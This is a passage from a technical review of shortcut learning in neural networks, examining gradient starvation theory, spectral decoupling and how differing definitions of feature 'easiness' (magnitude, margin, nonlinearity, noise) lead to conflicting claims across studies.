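A network that represents both the background and the bird may still use only one of them. Gradient starvation would explain this by the shrinking gradient weight, but this doesn't determine which feature the network uses. In the 2018 version of the theory, it uses the more frequent feature, and in the 2020 version it uses the stronger one.

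### Starvation by frequency

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes and colleagues analyse a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Every example of one class contains a feature x₁, and a fraction p of them also contain a feature x₂ of the same size. Neither feature appears in the other class, so each is conclusive evidence. If a and b are the hidden layer's responses to x₁ and x₂, and v is the output weight, they grow at the rates

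a′ = v · [ p/(1 + exp(v(a + b))) + (1 − p)/(1 + exp(va)) ]

b′ = v · p/(1 + exp(v(a + b))).

The fractions with exponentials are gradient weights, multiplied by how often each kind of example occurs. Every example trains a, but only those containing x₂ train b, so b grows at most p times as fast as a.

Suppose training stops once every example of the class has a probability of at least 1 − ε of being classified correctly. Theorem 6.1 states that, if x₂ has no head start, an input containing only x₂ then gets a probability of at most

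1 / (1 + exp(−p · log((1 − ε)/ε))).

With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, this is 72%, while an input containing only x₁ gets 99.99%. Without x₁, the network would have to learn x₂ fully to reach the required confidence on the examples containing x₂, so x₁ does suppress x₂.

However, this bound doesn't require the gradient weight to shrink. If all gradient weights stayed equal, b would still grow p times as fast as a, and the result would again be 72%. Solving the two equations with v fixed at 1 gives about 66%, so the shrinkage accounts for only about 6 points here. Most of the gap comes from the rarity of x₂ and the stopping rule.

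Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a deep network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening the dogs and darkening the cats. It classified all the altered test images correctly but only 43.2% of the original ones. They conclude that brightness, the most frequent feature, had starved the others. But brightness also covers the whole image and needs only a simple threshold, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

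### From frequency to strength

*Gradient Starvation* replaces frequency with strength, which it defines for networks in the lazy regime. There, the outputs on the n training examples are a linear function of the parameters,

ŷ = Φθ,

with outputs and parameters both measured from their starting values. Row i of Φ is the gradient of the output on example i. The features come from this matrix in three steps:

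1. Multiply each row of Φ by its label, +1 or −1. In matrix form this is YΦ, where Y has the labels on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
2. Take the singular value decomposition, YΦ = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and these are the features. The diagonal entries of S are their strengths, s_j. The entry u_ij of U is the weight of feature j in example i.
3. Define the network's response to the features as z = UᵀYŷ = SVᵀθ. The signed output on example i is then the sum of u_ij z_j over all features.

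The loss is cross-entropy plus a ridge penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖². Let α_i be the gradient weight of example i. At the optimum, the pull of the examples balances the pull of the penalty, which gives

z* = (1/λ) S²Uᵀα.

Pezeshki and colleagues find α by gradient ascent on an equivalent problem, the dual, in which the gradient weights are the unknowns:

dα/dt = η [ log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ) US²Uᵀα ].

The logarithm is the signed output that would produce a gradient weight of α, and the expression with S² is the signed output that the parameters produce. The two are equal at the optimum. Training reaches the same solution as the dual equation by a different path, so the theory describes the trained network but not the order in which it learns features.

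Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

which means that making feature i stronger would leave the trained network with a smaller response to feature j.

### Where the labels enter

Multiplying Φ by Y, the diagonal matrix of +1 and −1 labels, doesn't change its singular values, because Y² is the identity matrix and so (YΦ)ᵀ(YΦ) = ΦᵀΦ. Relabelling every image at random would therefore leave every feature's strength unchanged. How well a feature predicts the label depends instead on the signs in its column of U. The feature indicates the right label on examples where the entry is positive and the wrong label where it is negative.

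This qualifies the objection by Hermann and colleagues that strength confounds predictivity with availability. Strength doesn't depend on the labels when the inputs are fixed, but it can depend on how far apart the classes are. In a linear model, a feature with amplification a, class means of ±μ and a noise variance of 1 has, taken alone,

s² = n a² (μ² + 1).

In their synthetic data, raising a feature's predictivity from 0.85 to 0.9 increases s² by 27%, whereas amplifying the feature by a factor of 64 multiplies s² by 4,096. For a feature whose value is always +a or −a, s² is na² at any predictivity. The objection is therefore correct where greater predictivity comes from wider class separation, but scale has a much larger effect in these data.

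The features in this theory are also singular directions, rather than the bird or the background themselves. In the two-coefficient model of 100 Waterbirds images, these directions are background + bird, with s² = 190, and bird − background, with s² = 10. Only the sum contributes to the output on the 95 ordinary images, and only the difference contributes on the 5 exceptions. No image involves both directions, so neither starves the other. The fall to 19% in the pull on the bird's own coefficient therefore isn't gradient starvation in the formal sense.

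If the background matched the label on all 100 images, the two coordinates would form a single direction. A larger background coordinate would then contribute most of the output, by the sharing rule for redundant features. But in the theory the two coordinates would be one feature, so there would be no other feature to starve.

### When a stronger feature starves a weaker one

Theorem 2 concerns the smallest case, with two examples and two features:

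| | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | √(1 − δ²) | −δ |
| Example 2 | δ | √(1 − δ²) |

The small positive number δ is the coupling. If δ were 0, each feature would belong to one example and neither feature would affect the other. The theorem states that if δ is positive and s₁ is greater than s₂, then dz₂*/d(s₁²) is negative. This means z₂* falls as s₁² grows, so feature 1 starves feature 2.

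The proof in *Gradient Starvation* approximates log(1 − α) by −α. A derivation that keeps the exact logistic loss shows more clearly what the result depends on. Set λ = 1 (for other values, s²/λ replaces s²), and let

q = α(1 − α),

which is how fast an example's gradient weight falls as its signed output rises. To first order in δ,

z₂* ≈ s₂²α₂ − δ s₂² (α₁ + q₂z₁) / (1 + q₂s₂²),

where the quantities on the right take their values at δ = 0. Raising s₁² has two opposing effects:

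- z₁ rises at a rate of α₁/(1 + q₁s₁²). Example 2 contains some of feature 1, so its signed output rises and its pull towards feature 2 weakens.
- α₁ falls at a rate of q₁α₁/(1 + q₁s₁²). Feature 2 has a negative weight in example 1, so that example now pulls against feature 2 less.

Together they give

dz₂*/d(s₁²) ≈ δ s₂² α₁ (q₁ − q₂) / [(1 + q₁s₁²)(1 + q₂s₂²)].

When feature 1 is stronger, the model is more confident about example 1, so q₁ is less than q₂ and the derivative is negative. At equal strengths, the two effects cancel.

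They also cancel with squared loss, where the pull of an example falls at a constant rate and so q₁ = q₂. In fact, for squared loss with a target of 1 for every signed output, the solution for any number of examples is

z_j* = s_j²/(s_j² + λ) · Σ u_ij,

summed over the examples i. No other feature's strength appears in it. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that networks trained with squared loss are more robust because they avoid gradient starvation. But the sharing rule for redundant features and the shortcut bias that Hermann and colleagues found both occur with squared loss, so avoiding starvation doesn't remove every preference for large features.

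The next table gives the exact optimum for δ = 0.3, s₂² = 4 and λ = 1. These figures come from solving the equations above numerically, not from the paper, which plots a similar example with δ = 0.6.

| s₁² | Response z₁* | Response z₂* | Gradient weight of example 2 | Share of example 2's output from feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.31 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 62% |
| 16 | 2.50 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 45% |
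| 100 | 4.88 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 10.61 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 4% |

Doubling s₁ from 2 to 4 hardly changes the response to feature 2. The loss is severe only in the last row, where feature 1 is about 16 times as strong as feature 2. A theorem about the sign of a derivative doesn't show how large the effect is, but Pezeshki and colleagues do say that the harm arises when strengths differ greatly.

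### A strong feature with exceptions

In the theorem, feature 1 has a positive weight in both examples, so it is always right, while feature 2 is wrong on example 1. The stronger feature is therefore also the more predictive one, which is the reverse of the usual shortcut problem.

This follows partly from how the theory defines a feature. The columns of U are perpendicular, and two columns with only positive entries can't be. The theory therefore can't represent two distinct features that are both present in every example and always indicate the right label. Two features can both be right whenever they are present only if they never occur in the same example.

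A negative δ represents a shortcut, because the strong feature is then wrong on example 2 while the weak feature is right on both. The derivative changes sign, so strengthening the shortcut increases the response to the weak feature slightly. With δ = −0.3 and the other settings unchanged, z₂* rises from 1.31 at s₁² = 4 to 1.34 at s₁² = 100, and approaches 1.36 as s₁² grows without limit. With δ = +0.3, z₂* falls towards zero as s₁² grows.

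The difference arises because strengthening the shortcut makes the exception harder to classify. The exception's gradient weight therefore stays high, and it keeps pushing the model to use the weak feature. A larger model could instead fit the exception using noise, as in the analysis by Puli and colleagues, but the two-example model contains no noise.

The 2018 setting does match the theorem. Suppose p = 0.1, the two features are inputs to a linear model, and only the class that contains them is considered. One singular direction is nearly x₁ and is positive on every example. The other is nearly x₂, is positive where x₂ is present and slightly negative elsewhere, and has an s² about 11 times smaller. Frequency is therefore one source of strength, because s² sums a feature's squared contributions over all the examples.

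### How the six notions enter

Only signal magnitude corresponds directly to feature strength. The other kinds of easiness matter to the extent that they change s, U or the kernel that determines s and U.

| Notion of easiness | Where it enters the theory |
|---|---|
| Signal magnitude | Directly, through s |
| Input dimension | Footprint enters through s, and noise dimension through both s and U. Subspace dimension doesn't enter. |
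| Margin | Not directly, because s sums over all examples and a margin depends on the hardest one |
| Degree of nonlinearity | Through the kernel |
| Noise level | Label noise enters through U, and feature noise through both s and U |
| Linear decodability | Partly through the kernel, but a probe can ignore s |

In a linear model, a feature that appears as k identical coordinates of amplitude a has s² = nka², so s grows in proportion to the feature's magnitude a and, as in the √k rule, to the square root of its footprint k. Lim and colleagues found a similar relationship in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer. They enlarged a patch in images of handwritten digits from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, and the patch's label aligned better with the top eigenvectors of the NTK as the patch grew.

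A feature's nonlinearity matters only because common kernels give simple functions more weight. Suppose the inputs are 100 random bits. Under the quadratic approximation to the ReLU kernel that Hermann and colleagues use, a single bit has 100 times the s² of a product of two bits. The linear feature is therefore far stronger in a network with this kernel, even though both features take the values +1 and −1. A kernel that favoured products of bits could reverse the ranking, and the starvation theorem would still apply.

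Noise can make a feature stronger, the opposite of what theories of noise predict. In a linear model, a feature with class means of ±1 and noise of variance σ² has an s² of n(1 + σ²), which increases with the noise. In the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, the direction that averages the core coordinates has a mean square of 200, compared with 101 for the shortcut, when each is taken separately. Large models nevertheless relied on the shortcut. Greater strength doesn't guarantee greater reliance, because random variation adds to strength without helping to predict the label.

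Linear decodability is related to strength because the gradient for the output weights is the activity of the last hidden layer. Anything a linear probe can read from that layer of the untrained network is therefore also a linear function of the rows of Φ. But strength depends on the scale of the signal, which has little effect on probe accuracy.

### The two-moons illustration

*Gradient Starvation* introduces the phenomenon with a network of 500 hidden ReLU units that learns to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. When no straight line separates the groups, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the groups are shifted slightly so that they become linearly separable with a margin of 0.1, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passes very close to the data. Training longer, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation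 and the Adam optimiser don't restore the curved boundary.

Theorem 2 doesn't directly explain this change, because it applies when s₁ changes and U stays fixed. Shifting the points slightly should barely alter the untrained network's gradients, and so should barely alter the strengths. But the shift removes every exception to a straight boundary, which makes a linear rule sufficient, so the illustration depends mainly on the degree of nonlinearity and on predictivity.

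The sign of the coupling may explain why so small a shift matters. As long as the horizontal coordinate has exceptions, those examples keep large gradient weights and pull the network towards the vertical coordinate. Once the exceptions are gone, that pull shrinks on every example. This explanation fits the result, but it extends the two-example calculation to a nonlinear network trained in the rich regime.

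### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues designed spectral decoupling to prevent starvation. In their theory, its penalty on the outputs, (λ/2)‖ŷ‖², replaces the ridge penalty on the weights. Repeating the derivation of the dual equation gives

dα/dt = η [ log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ ].

S and U cancel out, so each example has its own equation, and changing the strength of one feature no longer affects the response to another.

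All these equations are identical, so at the optimum every example has the same signed output, m. The response to feature j is

z_j* = m · Σ u_ij,

again summed over examples. It depends on how consistently the feature agrees with the labels and not on its strength.

Puli and colleagues interpret spectral decoupling differently, as a form of margin control that works because it encourages equal outputs. The formula for z_j* suggests that the two interpretations lead to the same solution when the cancellation is exact. The cancellation is exact only if UUᵀ is the identity matrix, which means the model must be able to give the training examples any set of outputs. A linear model with fewer weights than examples can't do this. Puli and colleagues point out that their linear task also violates an assumption behind Theorem 2, yet spectral decoupling still reduces reliance on the shortcut on that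 task. Of the two interpretations, only the equal-outputs one covers this case.

Neither interpretation implies that a network will use every available feature. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) tested spectral decoupling on images made of four blocks, one of them a handwritten digit, where all four predicted the label in training. Accuracy was 99.1% on one test set but between 49.8% and 50.7% on the other three, where chance was 50%. The network relied only on the digit, as ordinary networks did. A network that uses only the digit can give every training image the same signed output, so the penalty does not push it to use another block. The features are much closer to equally predictive in this test than in the better-known tests below.

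### Coloured digits and celebrity faces

The best-known evidence for spectral decoupling comes from Colored MNIST. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, but 25% of the labels are wrong. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label on 90% of images in one part of the training data and 80% in the other. In the test data, the colour matches on only 10%.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
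|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The improvement is large, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of easiness. Shape can predict at most 75% of the training labels, so colour is the more predictive feature in both parts of the training data. Even the best classifier for those data would go by colour when the two features disagree. The network's failure on the test data could therefore be due to colour's greater predictivity alone.

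Pezeshki and colleagues tuned all the methods on the test data, so they treat the result only as a probe. They applied the penalty from step 450, when ordinary overfitting also began. Because the two coincided, they suggest it might be possible to choose the timing without the test data.

When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, ordinary training and spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both networks had learned colour. The penalty didn't stop the network from learning this shortcut, but it made the network much less confident in predictions based on colour alone, so shape could override colour when both were present.

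On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.35% to 83.24%. Average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. The worst group was blond men, who make up only 0.85% of the training images. However, this experiment used a modified penalty,

(λ/2)(ŷ − γ)²,

with a separate λ and target γ for each class. The researchers chose all four numbers for the best worst-group performance. As in the experiments by Puli and colleagues, some of the gain may come from correcting the imbalance between the classes.

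The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Puli and colleagues also tuned ordinary training, and in their comparison spectral decoupling added only about 9 points on CelebA. When they tuned both methods without group labels, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 57.5% to 70.3%, a gain of about 13 points instead of 43.

Spectral decoupling also raised image classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 under small adversarial changes from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 93%. This is evidence of wider input-space margins, but it doesn't show which features the networks used or whether one had starved another.

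### What the lazy regime leaves out

The theory computes each feature's strength from the untrained network and assumes it stays fixed. But Pezeshki and colleagues ran all their experiments in the rich regime, where training changes the gradients and can make a weak feature stronger. Their experiments therefore test whether the remedy works outside the theory's assumptions, but not whether the initial strengths predict which feature starves.

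George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, derive the difference between the regimes in a simple linear model with squared loss, in which each direction's coefficient is half the square of a trainable weight. Let μ be the squared singular value of a direction, and c the size of the labels' component along it. If all directions start with the same small coefficient, the speed of learning is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

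- μ in the lazy regime, and
- c√μ in the rich regime.

For example, suppose one direction has μ = 4 and c = 1, and another has μ = 1 and c = 3. The network learns the first direction four times as fast as the second in the lazy regime, but learns the second 1.5 times as fast as the first in the rich regime. Agreement with the labels affects speed only in the rich regime, so a measure of how quickly a network learns a feature in that regime has to combine strength with predictivity, which Hermann and colleagues want to keep separate.

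George and colleagues also compared the regimes on CelebA and Waterbirds. They trained some networks normally and kept others close to the lazy regime by multiplying the change in the output by 100 and reducing the learning rate to match. Early in training, when both groups had learned the ordinary examples equally well, the normally trained networks did worse on the exceptions. The difference largely disappeared later, and on Waterbirds the normally trained networks ended slightly ahead. Lazy-regime theory may therefore underestimate how much networks rely on shortcuts early in training.

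Rich training could also make starvation worse. When the initial weights are very small, the model of George and colleagues nearly finishes learning each direction before starting the next. With cross-entropy, the first feature could then reduce the gradient weights before the second started to grow. Their analysis can't confirm this because it uses squared loss, under which the directions don't compete.

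## Why different definitions lead to conflicting claims

Two features can change places when the definition of easy changes. In the following example, each input has three coordinates. The last two, x₂ and x₃, are +1 or −1 at random, and the label is their product,

y = x₂x₃,

which is an XOR. The first coordinate is a small copy of the label,

x₁ = a·y, with a = 0.1.

Either feature alone gives the right label on every example.

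| Notion of easiness | x₁ | XOR of x₂ and x₃ | Easier feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal magnitude | 0.1 | 1 in each coordinate | XOR |
| Input dimension, as footprint | 1 coordinate | 2 coordinates | XOR |
| Input dimension, as subspace | 1 direction | 2 directions | x₁ |
| Input-space margin | 0.1 | 1 | XOR |
| Degree of nonlinearity | 1 linear piece | 2 linear pieces | x₁ |
| Noise level | None | None | Neither |
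| Linear decodability from the raw input | 100% | 50% (chance) | x₁ |

All of these rankings are correct. To predict which feature a model will use, a theory also needs a rule for how much of one kind of easiness makes up for a lack of another.

### An exchange rate between magnitude and nonlinearity

In the lazy regime, the kernel sets this exchange rate. Let u be the inner product of two inputs x and x′, and let the kernel be

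c₀ + c₁u + c₂u².

The linear term contains c₁x₁x₁′, which equals c₁a²yy′. When u² is multiplied out, the product of x₂x₃ and x₂′x₃′ appears twice, which gives 2c₂yy′. Every other term averages to zero when multiplied by the label. The minimum-norm solution therefore divides its output between x₁ and the XOR in the ratio

c₁a² to 2c₂.

This is the sharing rule for redundant features, with the kernel's coefficients included. When training starts from zero with squared or logistic loss, the split is the same at every step because the four kinds of example always have equal gradient weights.

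For the kernel (1 + u)², c₁ is 2 and c₂ is 1, so the ratio is a² to 1. The linear feature supplies 1% of the output at a = 0.1, 50% at a = 1 and 90% at a = 3, although its degree of nonlinearity is the same in all three cases.

The rate also depends on the kernel. The approximate ReLU kernel that Hermann and colleagues use depends on the cosine between two inputs instead of u. If all inputs have length L, the ratio becomes a²L² to 1. With only the three coordinates, L² is about 2, and the linear feature supplies 2% of the output at a = 0.1. Adding 97 random bits raises L² to about 99, and the linear feature then supplies half of the output, given enough data. Adding irrelevant coordinates can therefore change which of two features is easier, even though the features themselves stay the same.

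These are kernel calculations, so they don't show what networks in the rich regime do. The max-margin result that Morwani and colleagues rely on gives a different answer for the same four kinds of example when applied to an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. In the max-margin solution, the network follows the XOR if a is below 1/√5 (about 0.45) and uses x₁ alone if a is above it. This change is abrupt, whereas the kernel's is gradual. Training may stop long before it reaches this solution.

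### Scaled shortcuts in linear models

Hermann and colleagues found relatively little availability bias in linear networks, whereas Puli and colleagues found that a linear model relied so heavily on a scaled shortcut that its test accuracy was below 40%. Both results concern signal magnitude, but Hermann and colleagues used squared loss, 3,200 examples and 100 epochs, while Puli and colleagues used logistic loss, 1,000 examples and 50,000 epochs.

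The inputs also differ, and this matters more than the number of examples. In the first study, each input has 100 coordinates but is a combination of the same two directions. A linear model therefore effectively has two weights to fit 3,200 examples, so it can't memorise exceptions. In the second study, 298 coordinates contain independent noise, which is enough for the model to memorise the 100 or so exceptions.

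The next table shows what a linear model relies on after long training with each combination of data and loss.

| Data | Squared loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two noisy features, no noise coordinates | Both features, in the optimal proportion | Both features, in the optimal proportion |
| Exact core feature, 298 noise coordinates, 1,000 examples | The core feature only | Mainly the shortcut, with memorised exceptions |

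In the first row, the loss makes no difference because, with enough data from two Gaussian classes of equal covariance, logistic regression finds the same direction as linear discriminant analysis. In the second row, squared loss has a unique solution that uses only the core feature. The shortcut dominates only when logistic loss is combined with the noise coordinates.

Training time can also reverse the answer, as it did in the earlier Waterbirds calculation with an enlarged background. When a model is trained on the two informative coordinates from Puli and colleagues' data, with unlimited examples, squared loss and a step size of 0.01, the shortcut contributes more to the output than the core feature for about the first 160 steps, and less after that.

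### Margins for and against simplicity

Shah and colleagues describe simplicity bias as working against large input-space margins, while Morwani and colleagues derive it from maximising a different quantity, the normalised margin.

Both can be true of one network. Suppose that the data meet the assumptions of Morwani and colleagues, with a linear coordinate that is at least 1 in the positive class and at most −1 in the negative class. Another 100 coordinates are close to 0 in the negative class and close to either −1 or +1 in the positive class. By their theorem, the network with the largest normalised margin uses only the linear coordinate, so the nearest examples are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. But examples from opposite classes are at least about

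√(2² + 100) = 10.2

apart, so a curved boundary could leave a distance of 5.1 on each side. Bending the boundary around 100 coordinates would require larger weights for the same output, which lowers the normalised margin. The network therefore has the largest possible normalised margin but only a fifth of the available input-space margin.

In the linear model of Puli and colleagues, the two margins are equal, so their result needs a different explanation. Their shortcut classifier keeps the training examples far from the boundary. In the earlier calculation with 20 exceptions and 2,000 dimensions, its margin is about 4.5, compared with 1 for the core feature alone. This wide margin depends on memorised noise patterns that don't recur in new exceptions.

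The two results also differ in loss, training time and amount of data. The theorem by Shah and colleagues covers a few training steps with hinge loss on a finite training set, while the result by Morwani and colleagues covers the end of training with cross-entropy on the whole distribution.

The two theories disagree about a linear feature with a small margin. Shah and colleagues say that the network still uses the linear feature when that feature's margin is much smaller than the slab's. In the XOR example, however, the network with the largest normalised margin follows the XOR whenever a is below 0.45. A network could satisfy both theories by learning the linear feature first and moving to the nonlinear one much later. Shah and colleagues stopped their main experiments after 500 epochs, or earlier if the loss fell below 0.01, which may be too soon to see this change.

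### Never learned, or learned in the end

In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, networks with a simple feature available ignored the complex ones completely. Qiu and colleagues report that their network always fitted the complex feature eventually, even when the simple one agreed with it on 99% of examples. Shah and colleagues measure complexity by the number of linear pieces, while Qiu and colleagues measure it by the computation that learning requires. Both studies use losses that shrink as the model becomes confident, so the loss doesn't explain the conflict.

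Predictivity explains the part of the conflict that concerns noiseless data. Qiu and colleagues derived a factor of 4λ(1 − λ) for the complex feature's gradient, where λ is the fraction of examples on which the two features agree. This factor is small at λ = 0.99 but zero at λ = 1. In the main experiments of Shah and colleagues, the simple feature was always right, so the formula predicts that the networks would stop learning the complex feature, which is what happened.

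It doesn't explain their experiment with a noisy linear feature, where a threshold on the feature mislabelled about 5% of examples. The amount of data is the likelier reason there. The networks trained for up to 10 million updates on a fixed set of 40,000 examples, about 2,000 of them exceptions. Depending on the batch size, that is between 1,000 and 64,000 passes through the data, so the networks had many chances to memorise the exceptions. Qiu and colleagues drew new examples at every step, which makes memorisation useless.

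But memorisation may not be the whole explanation. When Shah and colleagues used stronger weight decay, the networks did not memorise the exceptions, but they did not learn the complex features either, and accuracy was still 95% on both training and test data after 10 million updates. Weight decay also penalises the large weights that a complex boundary may need, so it may itself have prevented the networks from learning those features. Training the same networks without strong weight decay on an endless supply of new examples would test whether memorisation alone explains the failure.

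The claim that the complex feature is always learned in the end may also fail for small networks. Qiu and colleagues point out that the units that learn the simple feature keep representing it, which may leave too few units for the complex one.

### Three ways to add dimensions

The claim that a large footprint makes a feature easier is compatible with the claim that networks prefer low-dimensional predictors. Hermann and colleagues measured footprint in image networks trained with squared loss for up to 100 epochs. Morwani and colleagues counted the directions a predictor depends on after long training with cross-entropy.

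In the XOR example, a feature's footprint and the number of directions it needs have different effects. Under the kernel (1 + u)², replacing x₁ with 100 identical copies raises the linear feature's share from 1% to 50%, because by the √k rule the copies act like one coordinate of size 1. The feature's footprint is now 100 times larger, but it still needs only one direction. If the XOR is instead replaced with a product of three bits, the new feature has a larger footprint than the XOR and needs three directions. The kernel has no cubic term, so the product contributes nothing to the output and x₁ contributes all of it, however small a is.

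Irrelevant coordinates are a third kind of dimension. They helped the linear feature in the cosine calculation, and in the data of Puli and colleagues they helped the shortcut by making memorisation easy. In other cases they have no visible effect. Shah and colleagues trained networks on inputs with 2, 5 or 10 dimensions, of which between one and six were 7-slabs, and every network relied only on the linear coordinate. The number of input dimensions alone therefore doesn't predict whether a feature becomes easier.

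### Architecture or loss

Clear definitions don't resolve one disagreement, which is about why models rely on shortcuts. Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias "an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures". Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut reliance to a loss that favors large margins, and propose changing the loss to remove it.

Each side has evidence that the other has trouble explaining. If margin maximisation is the main cause, squared loss should protect a network because it rewards equal outputs, but the ReLU networks of Hermann and colleagues relied too much on amplified shortcuts under that loss. Puli and colleagues trained the same small nonlinear network on their synthetic task with different losses, and its test accuracy was worse than chance with cross-entropy but 100% with margin-control losses.

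The studies used different data, so neither result refutes the other. The core feature predicted the label only 90% of the time in one study, so no model could fit the data using that feature alone, whereas it always predicted the label in the other. A direct test would be to train a ReLU network with squared loss, until the loss stops falling, on data with a perfectly predictive core feature and an amplified shortcut. If the network still relied on the shortcut, nonlinearity would be a separate cause of that reliance.

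Puli and colleagues also argue that simplicity bias describes only early training and can't explain why a network fails to learn a better feature later. This is a fair objection to a theorem about the first few steps, but a weaker one to the result of Morwani and colleagues, which is about the end of training.

### Do the notions agree in natural data?

These conflicts would matter little in practice if Paren is right that the measures of simplicity are likely to be "highly correlated" outside carefully constructed examples. The XOR example is constructed. In a photograph of a gull, by contrast, the lake is larger than the bird, more uniform in colour and probably easier to separate with a simple boundary. If most shortcuts are like this, any of the measures would identify them.

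This is a conjecture about natural data, and his experiments don't test it, because they use only parities of bits. Even a high correlation would leave many disagreements. If two measures follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of r, they rank a random pair of features in opposite orders with probability

arccos(r)/π.

Two measures of simplicity with a correlation of 0.9 disagree about which feature is simpler in 14% of pairs. With six measures, each correlated at 0.9 with the others, all six would agree on only about two thirds of pairs. The disagreements would also include many of the cases that theories of shortcuts most need to explain, where a feature looks simple but the network ignores it.

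Correlated measures can also lead to different predictions when the data changes. Hermann and colleagues removed the high spatial frequencies from the backgrounds of Waterbirds images and left the birds sharp. The blurred backgrounds were simpler than the originals by the frequency measure, yet the networks relied on them less. Blurring also removes information about the background, so this isn't a clean test of frequency. But someone who used low frequency as a substitute for easiness in general would have wrongly predicted that the networks would rely on the blurred backgrounds more.

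The results Paren reports also suggest that noise and length are different properties. Transformers handled noisy features better than multilayer perceptrons did, but handled long ones worse. If noise and length measured the same thing, an architecture that handled one better should also have handled the other better. The comparison has confounds, but they don't make noise and length interchangeable.

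His argument is weakest for magnitude, because its correlation with the other measures depends on how people prepare their data. Scaling every coordinate to the same variance, which is a common step, could remove the correlation.

### Easy because learned first

Hermann and colleagues define availability, and Qiu and colleagues define complexity, by how a network behaves rather than by a property of the feature. The objection to such definitions is that they can't explain the behaviour they refer to. If "easy" means "learned first", then "the network learned the water first because it was easier" means only that the network learned the water first.

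The objection is right about that sentence but doesn't apply to every use of the definitions. Qiu and colleagues know from learning theory that a 10-bit parity takes longer to learn than a 4-bit one. They ask how much the presence of the shorter parity delays learning of the longer one. The time each parity takes to learn on its own doesn't logically determine this delay, so a prediction of the delay based on those times could have failed. It partly did, since even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. Marty and colleagues likewise measured each feature on its own before predicting when a network would switch between them.

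Hermann and colleagues avoid circular reasoning in their synthetic data because they choose how much to amplify a feature before training, then observe whether this changes the model's reliance on it. Their method can show that a specific property matters. When models overuse backgrounds in ordinary Waterbirds images, we can only conclude that some property of the backgrounds matters, without knowing which one.

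A behavioural measure could still be useful without explaining easiness if features kept the same ranking across settings, because a researcher could then measure easiness on a small network and apply the result to a large one. The evidence so far suggests that rankings change with the setting. Changing the optimiser from gradient descent to Muon changed whether a network relied more on a digit or on a bright pixel, and pretraining changed whether a network favoured the true label or a shortcut. A ranking that holds only for one combination of architecture, optimiser and starting weights depends on that combination as much as on the features.

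### Testing one notion at a time

An experiment on one notion has to change that property and keep the others fixed, which is harder than it sounds. Multiplying a coordinate by ten changes both its magnitude and its margin. To separate the two, consider two coordinates with these values in the positive class and the same values with a minus sign in the negative class:

- Coordinate A is 0.2 on half of the examples and 1.4 on the other half.
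- Coordinate B is 0.5 on 80% of the examples and 2.0 on the other 20%.

A and B both have an average of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.6 and a root-mean-square size of 1. Both classify every example correctly with a threshold at zero. Their margins differ, at 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B.

If the two coordinates vary independently within each class, a linear model trained with squared loss on enough data gives them equal weight throughout training, because its weights depend only on the coordinates' averages and variances. The max-margin classifier gives B two and a half times the weight of A, because it depends on the examples where both coordinates are smallest. If a network preferred B under logistic loss but not under squared loss, that would be good evidence that margin, rather than magnitude, caused the preference.

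Comparable changes exist for the other notions, though most of them have a side effect.

| Notion | Change to make | What still changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal magnitude | Multiply the feature by a constant | The margin |
| Footprint | Copy the feature into k coordinates and divide each by √k | The size of each coordinate |
| Margin | Move the smallest values, but keep the average and variance | The shape of the distribution |
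| Degree of nonlinearity | Split the classes into more intervals, with equal gaps | The frequency, and often the first gradient |
| Feature noise | Add variation that never crosses the boundary, then restore the original scale | The margin |
| Linear decodability | Pretrain the network on another task and leave the data alone | The scale at which the network represents the feature |

Besides keeping the gaps equal, Shah and colleagues adjusted the number of examples in the outermost slabs so that both classes had the same variance, and randomly rotated the inputs so that no feature lined up with a single input coordinate.

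Predictivity and the overlap between the features' errors also have to stay constant. Two features that are each right on 90% of examples are nearly redundant if they are wrong on the same examples, but a model can gain from using both if they are wrong on different ones. Hermann and colleagues compare the network with an optimal classifier, which keeps this gain from being mistaken for a bias.

The loss, optimiser, number of examples and number of steps need the same care, because each changed the answer in at least one of the cases above. Training time is easy to overlook when the size of the dataset varies. A Transformer learned 18-bit parity perfectly in Paren's longer runs, but its accuracy was still at chance after 10,000 steps. Anyone who stopped training there would have classed the feature as too complex for the network.
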